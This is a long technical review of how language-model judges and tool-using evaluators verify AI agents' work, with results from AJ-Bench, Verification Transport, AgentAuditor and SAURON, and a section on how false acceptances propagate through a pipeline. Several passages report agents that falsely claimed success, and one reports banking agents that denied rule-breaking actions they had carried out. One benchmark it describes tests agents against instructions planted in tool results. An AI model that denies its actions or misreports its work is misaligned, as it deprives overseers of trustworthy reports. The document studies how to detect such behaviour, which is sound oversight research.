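*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists with single verdicts on a task where the text contains all the evidence. The prompts set requirements that software can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. A model judged either the whole response at once or each requirement separately.

| Judge | Error | Whole response | Single requirement |
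|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | False rejection | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | False acceptance | 34% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False rejection | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False acceptance | 29% | 29% |

The two columns count different things, because a response passes only if it meets every requirement. If a response has three requirements and the smaller judge's errors on them are independent, the judge would reject about a third of correct responses (1 − 0.873³ = 0.33) and accept about 22% of those that break one requirement (0.873² × 0.283 = 0.22). Both rates are still better than with a single verdict, but the gain is smaller than it appears in the table.

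The questions also have to fit the task. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had a model write a checklist for each of 87 agent tasks before the judge ran. The judge marked every item YES, NO or ABSTAIN, and could count only the tool outputs and file contents shown in the log, not the agent's claims. The scores separated passed from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same model gave one overall score, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero. A list of five questions used for every task reached only 0.613. The model that wrote the task-specific lists had also seen the benchmark's test program, which is usually not available in a pipeline.

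Other results are mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), judging coding runs on three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of writing checklists with eight models, using the lists only where repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the models compared two responses, but in none when they scored one response at a time, which is closer to what a pipeline's evaluator does.

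How a developer writes the list also matters. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* recommends writing the criteria before the judge sees the agent's work, as Self-Grounded Verification does with its notes. It also warns against criteria that depend on one another, because one mistake then counts several times. Its verifier scores the whole list twice, with and without the relevant screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something the screenshots don't support.

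### Comparing answers where they diverge

When several agents attempt the same subtask, a pipeline can take a majority vote, but models often share the same mistakes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose a system called AgentAuditor that examines only the disagreements:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
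2. It merges steps with similar meanings, which turns the separate solutions into a tree. Agreements form shared paths and disagreements form branches.
3. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch. It picks a branch by checking facts and arithmetic, logic, the problem's constraints, unsupported assumptions and unnecessary steps.
4. It follows that branch to the next fork, and so on to an answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

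The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that it couldn't succeed by choosing the more popular one.

In one example, the agents must calculate how many pizzas Kate needs for six friends, who eat 36 slices of cheese pizza and 24 of pepperoni in total. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so she needs 3 + 3 = 6 pizzas. One agent adds all the slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counts Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem mentions only what her friends eat. The vote picks a wrong answer, but AgentAuditor finds both mistakes by comparing the branches with the problem statement.

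Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of maths and general knowledge questions, AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. An ordinary judge that read the full solutions did about as well as the vote. The difference was largest on school maths problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of these, and the ordinary judge in 7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97% of the time. It also used fewer tokens per problem (973 compared with 1,762) because it didn't read every solution in full. But the agents were small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the gain on school maths fell below one percentage point with the most accurate of them.

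AgentAuditor can't supply an answer that no agent has found. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83.1% of the vote's errors. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the share was 76.2%. AgentAuditor corrected none of these 2,327 errors. When at least one agent was right, it corrected 65% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 48% on TriviaQA.

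Structured analysis also doesn't help when the agents agree, because there is no disagreement to examine. All three agents gave the same answer to 40% of the MuSiQue questions, and only 38% of those shared answers were right. An evaluator that treated agreement as proof would have accepted all of them.

### When the log doesn't contain the answer

In one of Qin and colleagues' runs, an agent had to build a pivot table from sales data. The log supported all nine checklist items, but the saved file failed the official tests. The judge had read the log correctly. The fault was in the saved file, and the log didn't show that file's final state.

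This problem was common on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items and gave the successful and failed runs the same score in 58 of 74 pairs. In one pair, both runs met every item on the list, and only the official tests revealed a difference.

People did little better with the same kind of record. Five annotators who weren't told the outcomes read logs of 96 runs from the original set of tasks. On average, they rated the progress of successful runs at 8.86 out of 10 and that of failed runs at 7.88. If careful readers see so little difference, a better prompt is unlikely to help the judge much.

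### The same run with parts hidden

The comparisons above vary the method of judging, while *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) varies the evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli show a judge a finished run in full, then the same run with part of it hidden. Because the run and the correct verdict stay the same, they can test whether a judge that was correct with the full run is still correct when it sees less. They call this *Verification Transport*.

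They hid evidence in three ways, each modelled on something that real pipelines do:

- **Merged steps:** one marker replaces a block of at least two tool calls and their results, as if the agent had used a single larger tool.
- **Delegated work:** a marker replaces a block of at least one tool call and its result, as if another agent had done that part. No other agent actually ran.
- **Compacted history:** a marker replaces the earlier part of the run, while recent steps, including the last tool call and its result, stay visible.

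Each run went through four protocols. In the *direct* protocol, the judge reads the run and gives a verdict. In the *evidence-citing* protocol, the judge first decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient, and must abstain if it isn't. In the *deliberative* protocol, the judge audits the evidence-citing verdict against the same evidence, then keeps it, changes it or abstains. Only the *evidence-seeking* protocol can bring in new evidence. In it, the judge may ask to see one hidden block but isn't allowed to abstain.

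The runs came from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cases | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 250 | Whether a particular step was correct |
| ATBench | 758 | Whether the agent acted safely |
| PlanRewardBench | 441 pairs | Which of two runs is better |
| AgentDojo | 754 | Whether the agent did the task without obeying instructions planted in tool results |

The seven judges were Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, Gemma 4 31B and 26B, and Llama 4 Maverick. Most are small or fast models, and larger ones might behave differently.

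The failure rate counts only cases that the judge got right when it saw the full run:

failure rate = (right on the full run, then wrong or missing) / (right on the full run)

In results pooled across all protocols, benchmarks and models, the judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when steps were merged, 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when the history was compacted.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

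The rates differ greatly between protocols. A missing verdict is usually an abstention, but can also be an unusable reply. Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up exactly.

| Protocol | Merged steps: all failures | Wrong verdict | Missing verdict | Delegated work: all failures | Compacted history: all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
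| Evidence-seeking | 25.0% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Evidence-citing | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Deliberative | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% | 50.2% | 30.7% |

The deliberative judge gave fewer wrong verdicts than the direct judge but far more missing ones. The direct judge looks three times as reliable in the totals because they count abstentions as failures, but abstaining can be the right response when the decisive step is hidden. In a pipeline, a missing verdict causes a delay or a request for more evidence, whereas a wrong one can send bad work to the next step.

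The deliberative judge's lower share of wrong verdicts doesn't show better judgment either. When steps were merged, it still gave a verdict in about 60% of the cases it had originally got right, and 15.6% of those verdicts were wrong (9.4 / 60.1), compared with 15.9% for the direct judge and 13.9% for the evidence-citing judge. Deliberation therefore made the judge answer less often, but its answers were hardly more accurate. A judge that could identify doubtful cases would have abstained mainly on those it would otherwise have got wrong.

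These comparisons are approximate because each protocol's failure rate is measured on its own set of initially correct verdicts. Suppose one protocol gets only the 60 easiest of 100 runs right and keeps all 60 when evidence is hidden, for a failure rate of 0%. Another gets the same 60 right plus 20 harder ones, then loses 10 of the harder ones. Its failure rate is 12.5%, but it still has 70 correct verdicts to the first protocol's 60. The starting sets did differ in the study. On full runs from AgentProcessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 55.5% with the evidence-citing protocol and 13.8% with the deliberative one, counting abstentions as errors.

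The models also differed in how readily they abstained. On AgentDojo with merged steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.4% of its correct verdicts with the direct protocol and 95.2% with the evidence-citing one. Gemma 4 26B lost 8.7% and 10.0%. The same instruction to abstain can therefore stop a pipeline almost completely with one model and change little with another.

Hiding evidence mostly pushed the judges towards acceptance on ATBench and AgentDojo, where verdicts amount to accepting or rejecting a run. Once part of the run was hidden, the direct judge accepted 41.3% of the bad runs it had correctly rejected before. The rate was 29.4% for the evidence-citing judge, 26.2% for the evidence-seeking one and 24.8% for the deliberative one. The judges less often changed a correct acceptance to a rejection, at rates of 5% to 13%. This is probably because one bad action is often the only sign of failure,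 and a marker can hide it.

A second audit of the same evidence did more harm than good by the study's measure. It fixed 8.7% of the first-stage verdicts that were wrong or missing, but spoiled 28.5% of those that were right. Some of the spoiled verdicts became abstentions, which may have been justified if the first verdict was a lucky guess. Even so, repeating the audit when a verdict is in doubt will often lose a correct verdict without adding any evidence.

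### Putting the evidence back

Sheshanarayana and Goli then restored the hidden blocks. Across all protocols, models and benchmarks, this recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. Recovery was somewhat lower for compacted history (79.8%) than for merged steps (87.9%) or delegated work (86.9%).

A smaller experiment tested how much detail the judge needed. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B on AgentProcessBench and ATBench.

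| What the judge received after a failure | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same evidence again | 22.5% to 33.1% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions and tools | 34.0% to 53.9% |
| The exact hidden record | 73.6% to 82.5% |

In the first row, repeating the question repaired some failures, so those failures came from unstable answers, not from the missing evidence. In the same settings, hiding three quarters of a block instead of one quarter raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 points. But repeating the question recovered far fewer verdicts than the exact record did, so most of the recovery depended on the missing content.

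The evidence-seeking judge could have obtained that content, but it requested a hidden block in only 37.4% of cases. Like EvoMAS's optional search tool, the option to request evidence helps little if the model judges it unnecessary.

In these experiments, the judge sees a marker when something is missing. Real pipelines often pass on a written summary instead, which may keep the important facts or may include a false claim that a step succeeded. The study doesn't measure how judges respond to such summaries.

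### What to pass to the evaluator

These results suggest that a pipeline should give its evaluator the original tool calls, with their arguments and results, for every step that the completion test depends on. A list of tool names isn't enough. If the full record is too long, the pipeline can shorten it and store the original blocks under identifiers so that the evaluator can retrieve them. Models often fail to request these blocks, so the software should automatically attach the ones needed for mandatory requirements. When work is delegated to a second agent, the evaluator needs that agent's tool results as well as its report.

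An evaluator should have a record of the agent's actions that is separate from the agent's messages. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents that handle bank customers' requests and found 287 episodes in which an agent broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of them, two judge models agreed that the agent had denied the action it had carried out. An evaluator that received only the conversation would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals. The scripted customer's follow-up questions assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials.

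Converting files to text can also remove evidence. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that some criteria depend on a file's internal structure or on the environment state, which a text version loses. A text copy of a spreadsheet may show a total without showing whether a formula calculated it or the agent typed it in. The evaluator should therefore have read-only access to the original file. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, each checklist item also stores the evidence behind its verdict, such as a service log entry. If a pipeline did the same, a person or a later evaluator could check an accepted subtask without repeating the whole evaluation.

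The evaluator also needs explicit permission to abstain, since models may otherwise guess. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research by Kirichenko and colleagues finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Abstaining is most useful when the evaluator names the missing evidence. The pipeline can then restore any evidence in the hidden part of the record and query the evaluator again, but if the record never contained the evidence, as with the sales file, someone or something has to inspect the file itself.

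## How much more accurate are tool-using evaluators, and how do they fail?

The clearest way to measure how much tools help is to have the same model judge the same work with and without them. *AJ-Bench*, released in April 2026, does this for 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. One example asks when the latest version of a technical report came out, and the agent answers August 9, 2025. A text-only judge can't tell whether that is right, but a tool-using evaluator opens the report's web page, finds that the date is September 19 and rejects the answer.

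### How AJ-Bench works

The tasks come from four existing benchmarks and cover three domains.

| Domain | Subset | Tasks | Trajectories | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Wide (collecting many items) | 9 | 27 | Majority vote of six models |
| Search | Deep (questions with several steps) | 52 | 156 | Human annotators |
| Data systems | Files | 24 | 129 | Test scripts and a manual check |
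| Data systems | Postgres databases | 18 | 100 | Test scripts and a manual check |
| Graphical interfaces | PowerPoint | 21 | 42 | Test scripts and a manual check |
| Graphical interfaces | Word | 12 | 24 | Test scripts and a manual check |
| Graphical interfaces | Excel | 19 | 38 | Test scripts and a manual check |

For deep search, annotators wrote criteria for each answer and labelled each criterion, and GPT-4.1 then split the answers into single items. For wide search, the six voters were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models. An evaluator that judged an item correctly would be marked wrong if most of the six made the same mistake.

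The researchers also tried to remove surface cues. They put the file and database trajectories into one format so that an agent's style wouldn't identify it. Because successful runs in graphical interfaces tend to be shorter than failed ones, they picked long successes and short failures. This makes the test a fairer measure of verification, but it also removes a clue that a text-only judge could use in ordinary work. They left out ambiguous and subjective tasks, which a real pipeline can't always avoid.

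For data systems and graphical interfaces, software replays the agent's recorded actions to recreate the end state, which the evaluator then inspects. The evaluator decides which tools to call.

### Scores with and without tools

The main comparison used GPT-5 mini, at low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives their F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs, with success as the positive class.

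| Subset | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
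| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every subset. GPT-5 mini gained 24 points on average in graphical interfaces, but only 6 in search and 4 in data systems. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more evenly, with 14, 14 and 9 points respectively.

The overall averages give each subset equal weight, so the 24 Word trajectories count as much as the 156 from deep search. Weighting by number of trajectories instead reduces GPT-5 mini's gain from 13.4 to 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek-V3.2's from 12.9 to 13.7. In 8 of the 14 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals with and without tools don't overlap. These intervals reflect only the variation between three runs on the same trajectories, so they understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

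A better model can matter more than tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools. The other twelve text-only models all scored below 70.

The researchers also tested four more models on wide search, files and PowerPoint. Tools raised the score in 11 of these 12 comparisons, and GLM-4.7's PowerPoint score doubled from 40 to 80. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

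The software around the model also affected scores. When the researchers rebuilt the evaluator with ReAct, a framework in which the model writes out its reasoning and next action at every step, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on wide search, below the 60.8 it had reached without tools. But DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.2 on PowerPoint with ReAct, 12 points higher than with the original framework.

### Which errors the tools removed

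F1 favours evaluators that accept a lot of work. The published error rates imply that about 66% of the deep search items are correct. An evaluator that accepted every item unread would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 1 / (0.66 + 1) = 0.80

By the same calculation, an evaluator that accepted everything would have an average F1 of about 67 across the seven subsets. Eight of the thirteen text-only models scored below that, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same. The error rates are therefore more informative than F1. The table shows how they changed when the models received tools. It omits DeepSeek-V3.2's Postgres results because the published recall and false rejection rates don't add up to 100%, as they should.

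| Subset | GPT-5 mini: false acceptance | GPT-5 mini: false rejection | DeepSeek-V3.2: false acceptance | DeepSeek-V3.2: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep search | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Postgres | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | – | – |
| PowerPoint | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
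| Word | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

The improvement is real, because balanced accuracy also rose, from 61% to 73% for GPT-5 mini, and from 65% to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the six subsets with usable figures. An evaluator that accepted everything would score 50% on this measure.

With tools, GPT-5 mini made fewer false rejections and fewer false acceptances on average. DeepSeek-V3.2's average false rejection rate fell from 36% to 17%, but its false acceptance rate hardly changed (33% to 31%). On the file tasks, it still accepted half of the failed work even though it could open the files.

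On deep search tasks, an evaluator's F1 can rise even as it accepts more wrong items. Out of 100 items, about 66 are correct and 34 are wrong. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 would reject 33 of the correct items and accept 7 of the wrong ones. With tools, it would reject 12 correct items and accept 12 wrong ones. Its F1 rises from 63 to 82, but in a pipeline it would let more mistakes through to the next subtask.

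The benchmark's rule that unverifiable claims fail may explain part of this change. Under that rule, a judge without a browser has reason to reject any claim it can't confirm. A judge with a browser can find pages that seem to support a claim, including some that don't actually support it.

Missing evidence also led to false rejections on PowerPoint, where GPT-5 mini without tools rejected two thirds of the correct trajectories. In one task, the agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The trajectory lists the screen coordinates of the agent's clicks and drag, but it is hard to tell from these where the image ended up. The tool-using evaluator read the *accessibility tree*, a text description of the elements on the screen. The image's left edge was at 930 pixels and the middle of the slide was at about 834, so the evaluator accepted the work.

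### Four kinds of failure

The researchers sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining errors by cause.

| Subset | Needed tool not called | Wrong tool | Tool output misread | Wrong reasoning from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 12% | About 0% | 57% | 31% |
| Deep search | 4% | 2% | 40% | 54% |
| Files | 5% | 2% | 56% | 37% |
| Postgres | 6% | 3% | 49% | 42% |
| PowerPoint | 22% | About 0% | 67% | 11% |
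| Word | About 0% | About 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Excel | 20% | About 0% | 60% | 20% |

The last two causes account for 78% to 100% of the errors in each subset, but some of the percentages are based on very few cases. The PowerPoint figures, for example, match counts of two, six and one out of nine errors.

The paper's example of a misread output is a bug in a neural network's code. One layer was set to take 256 input channels instead of 512. The agent left that layer alone and added an unrelated line elsewhere. The evaluator read the whole file but focused mostly on the logic of the new line. It never checked the layer's dimensions, and it accepted the work. The researchers conclude that it lacked the knowledge to find the bug and that the agent's edit distracted it. Running the module on a test input would probably have exposed the mismatch, but the evaluator only read the code.

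In the example of wrong reasoning, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The evaluator compared the files, found seven pairs of duplicates, and saw that the agent had moved only one file from each pair. It considered whether the instruction covered both copies, then called the agent's reading "defensible and consistent". But the benchmark's test script required both copies to be moved. The evaluator had all the facts it needed, and a more explicit completion test would probably have led it to the right verdict.

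The example of a missing tool call doesn't really fit its category. The agent had to find a maths paper and rename it `answer.html`, but it read 51 files and renamed none. The evaluator searched for `answer.html`, didn't find it and wrote that the agent had not created the required file, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the evaluator ran out of tokens before giving its verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier, incorrect output. A pipeline can guard against this by treating a missing or unclear verdict as an abstention.

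Long web pages may cause some of the misreadings in search. The evaluator reads a summary of these pages, written by the same model, instead of the full text. The summary can omit a date or condition that the verdict depends on.

### More reasoning, more turns and more inputs

More reasoning helped only up to a point in these tests, even if most errors come from misreading and bad reasoning. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. High effort scored higher than medium on both kinds of search but lower on the other five subsets. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In deep search, thinking mainly changed the mix of errors. The share from misread outputs fell from 40% to 30%, while the share from wrong reasoning rose from 54% to 68%.

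Allowing more turns helped more consistently. The researchers capped DeepSeek-V3.2 at between 1 and 32 turns on the files, PowerPoint, Word and Excel tasks. Scores rose with the cap on all four, most steeply when the cap was low, and Word and PowerPoint benefited most from long checks. Part of the early rise may come from the instructions, which for graphical interfaces require at least two evidence-gathering actions before a verdict. An evaluator with only one turn can't meet that requirement.

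Giving evaluators more kinds of input didn't always help. On Excel, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did best with both screenshots and the accessibility tree, scoring 92.3 and 90.0. On Word, the combination was the worst option for both models, at 54.5 and 66.7, compared with 76.9 and 91.7 for screenshots alone. The researchers suggest that the extra material distracted the evaluators. But there were only 24 Word trajectories, so a few verdicts can shift the score by many points.

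### Why tools showed no clear advantage on answer pairs

The November 2026 survey by You and colleagues reports a less favourable result. It compares judges on three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two fixed answers. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors when the style varies, and JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50. The table leaves out a fifth "agentic" system that divides its checks among several prompts.

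| Judge | Uses tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge, which was trained to run code while judging, leads on the first two benchmarks and roughly ties with the text-only judges on the third. The other three tool-using judges trail all the text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. You et al. conclude that there is "no uniform agentic advantage".

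The difference from *AJ-Bench* comes partly from the material. With answer pairs, the judge sees both answers and, for much of the chat and safety material, needs no outside facts to choose between them, so the pairs often test whether it can read well. *AJ-Bench* deliberately uses tasks whose outcome depends on web pages, files or applications, and it excludes search tasks with short answers that are easy to verify. Its results therefore show what tools can add when evidence is missing.

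The comparisons also differ in design. *AJ-Bench* varies the tools but keeps the model the same. The survey compares complete systems with different base models and training, and takes some scores from the original papers. For instance, VerifiAgent ran on a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, while the text-only judges are models of about the same size trained specifically to judge. The table therefore can't show how VerifiAgent would have done without its tools, or how RRM would have done with tools.

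Results are mixed even where running code should help. TIR-Judge beat the best text-only judge by 8 points on RM-Bench's maths pairs and 12 on its code pairs, but lost to the best text-only judge by 11 points on JudgeBench's maths pairs. You et al. acknowledge that such benchmarks only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

### Results with models from late 2026

The main *AJ-Bench* tests used models from 2025. More recent evaluators can be far more accurate, at least on their developers' own tests. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with four other evaluators, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first test had 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, and people had labelled about 30% of the criteria as unmet. The second had 637 pairs of trajectories, each with a clean run and a version with an injected fault.

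The F1 scores in the table use unmet criteria as the positive class, so they measure how well an evaluator finds failures and aren't comparable with the *AJ-Bench* scores. Gandalf is the evaluator from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, and Agent-as-a-Judge is the 2024 system by Zhuge and colleagues.

| Evaluator | Evidence | F1, human-labelled criteria | Injected faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
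|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | End state and trajectory | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | End state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | End state and trajectory | – | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | State before and after the run | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | End state and trajectory | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | Agent's final response | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Final response and trajectory | – | 84% | 13% |

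On the first test, SAURON's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 3% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 3% of the met ones. These error rates are much lower than any in *AJ-Bench*, but they are for single criteria rather than whole subtasks.

Access to tools didn't guarantee a good result. Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both the end state and the trajectory, but its F1 of 0.52 was only slightly better than the 0.46 an evaluator would get by rejecting everything. Its workflow was designed for code-generation tasks, which may explain why it did poorly on personal assistance tasks.

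The large gap between Autorubric and SAURON on the first test also overstates the value of tools, because Autorubric had only the agent's final response. The second test includes a fairer text-only judge, Autorubric with the full trajectory. It detected 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean runs, slightly better overall than Gandalf with the same trajectory. A strong model can find many of the injected faults by reading the trajectory.

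Judging by reading failed when the trajectory and the end state disagreed. In one group of faults, the agent's attempt to save or change something failed silently. Autorubric and Gandalf, even when given the trajectory, flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. SAURON caught every such fault without flagging any clean run, because it compares what the agent did with what the environment contains.

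Sanayei and colleagues then tested SAURON with parts removed on a smaller set of criteria. Hiding the trajectory lowered its F1 by 0.15, while switching off the separate check on each claim lowered it by only 0.03. In that test, having the relevant evidence mattered more than checking the claims drawn from it.

SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these, it interpreted the criterion more strictly than the annotators, for example by failing work over one clause when they considered the criterion met overall. Only three disagreements concerned the evidence itself. The duplicate-files case in *AJ-Bench* was also a dispute about what a requirement meant. As evaluators get better at reading evidence, vague completion criteria may become the main source of error.

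Evaluators still do poorly on long recordings. In TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent errors, an evaluator has to find each error in a recording and name its type. On 31 recordings of software tasks, SAURON found 43% of the error locations people had marked, but gave both the right location and the right type for only 10%. Gandalf's figures were 24% and 6%.

In the October 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, tools reduced both false acceptances and false rejections on Android phone tasks. A judge that used a single model call to assess the observations it was given accepted 15% of the failed runs and rejected 30% of the successful ones. VeriCUA, which used tools and the same Gemini 3 Flash model, accepted 8% and rejected 12%, counting its abstentions as rejections. Across phone, desktop and scientific tasks, it rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent had falsely reported success.

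A stronger model also helped VeriCUA more than it helped judges with fixed procedures. On the hardest recorded runs, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised VeriCUA's accuracy from 70.4% to 73.1%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for two judges that work through a list of key points or milestones.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (November 2026) also found that, on 445 command-line trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2.1, its evidence-gathering system was more accurate than the strongest language-model verifier tested. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the task's stated acceptance condition, and the system produced an input that demonstrated the violation.

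### Error rates depend on the agent

An evaluator's error rates can change when it judges a different agent. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a GPT-4o judge that read accessibility trees accepted 4.7% to 17.9% of failed trajectories, depending on which agent produced them. Error rates also varied by task. Fourteen model-based evaluators accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks no other agent had solved, compared with 23% to 26% on tasks at least one other agent had solved.

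Failures by the strongest agent were the most convincing. These patterns are observational and don't establish a cause. The link with other agents' success was about half as strong after the researchers accounted for differences between agents and benchmarks, and remained statistically clear for only 4 of 15 evaluators. Still, *AJ-Bench*'s graphical-interface trajectories come from older agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Failures by current agents may be harder to detect, so a developer can't assume an evaluator's published false acceptance rate will hold for a new agent.

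## What do wrong verdicts do to the rest of the pipeline?

A false acceptance passes bad work to the next subtask, and a false rejection makes the agent repeat good work. The harm from either error depends on how often the agent succeeds, how many subtasks there are, and what happens after a rejection.

### How likely accepted work is to be correct

Suppose the agent gets a subtask right with probability p. The evaluator accepts a share a of failed work and rejects a share r of correct work. An attempt can pass in two ways. Either the agent succeeds and the evaluator accepts the result, with probability p(1 − r), or the agent fails and the evaluator accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)a. The chance that an attempt passes is the sum:

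A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore:

C = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

If the agent can retry without limit and each attempt is independent of the last, it needs 1/A attempts on average to pass. Retrying doesn't change C, because a result that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. With five subtasks, the chance that all five accepted results are correct is C⁵.

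The table applies these formulas to an agent with p = 0.7, using error rates from the search tasks in *AJ-Bench*. GPT-5 mini's rates come from wide search and DeepSeek-V3.2's from deep search, so the two models aren't directly comparable.

| Evaluator | False acceptance | False rejection | Accepted work that is correct | All five correct | Attempts per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% | 17% | 1.0 |
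| GPT-5 mini, text only | 40% | 37% | 79% | 30% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, tools | 18% | 41% | 89% | 55% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | 21% | 49% | 85% | 45% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | 36% | 17% | 84% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Perfect evaluator | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.4 |

Even the text-only version of GPT-5 mini, which makes many mistakes of both kinds, nearly doubles the share of fully correct runs. Giving it tools nearly doubles that share again, but the whole run then takes about two more attempts (10.7 instead of 8.9).

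DeepSeek-V3.2's tools have a different effect. They cut the attempts for five subtasks from 12.0 to 7.3 but leave correctness almost unchanged, despite the large rise in F1. The reason is easier to see if the formula for C is written as odds:

C / (1 − C) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / a

The evaluator's acceptance multiplies the odds that work is correct by (1 − r)/a, the rate at which it accepts correct work divided by the rate at which it accepts failed work. Tools raised this ratio from 1.6 to 3.3 for GPT-5 mini. For DeepSeek-V3.2 they lowered it from 2.5 to 2.3, because the model accepted more correct work but its acceptance of failed work rose proportionally more.

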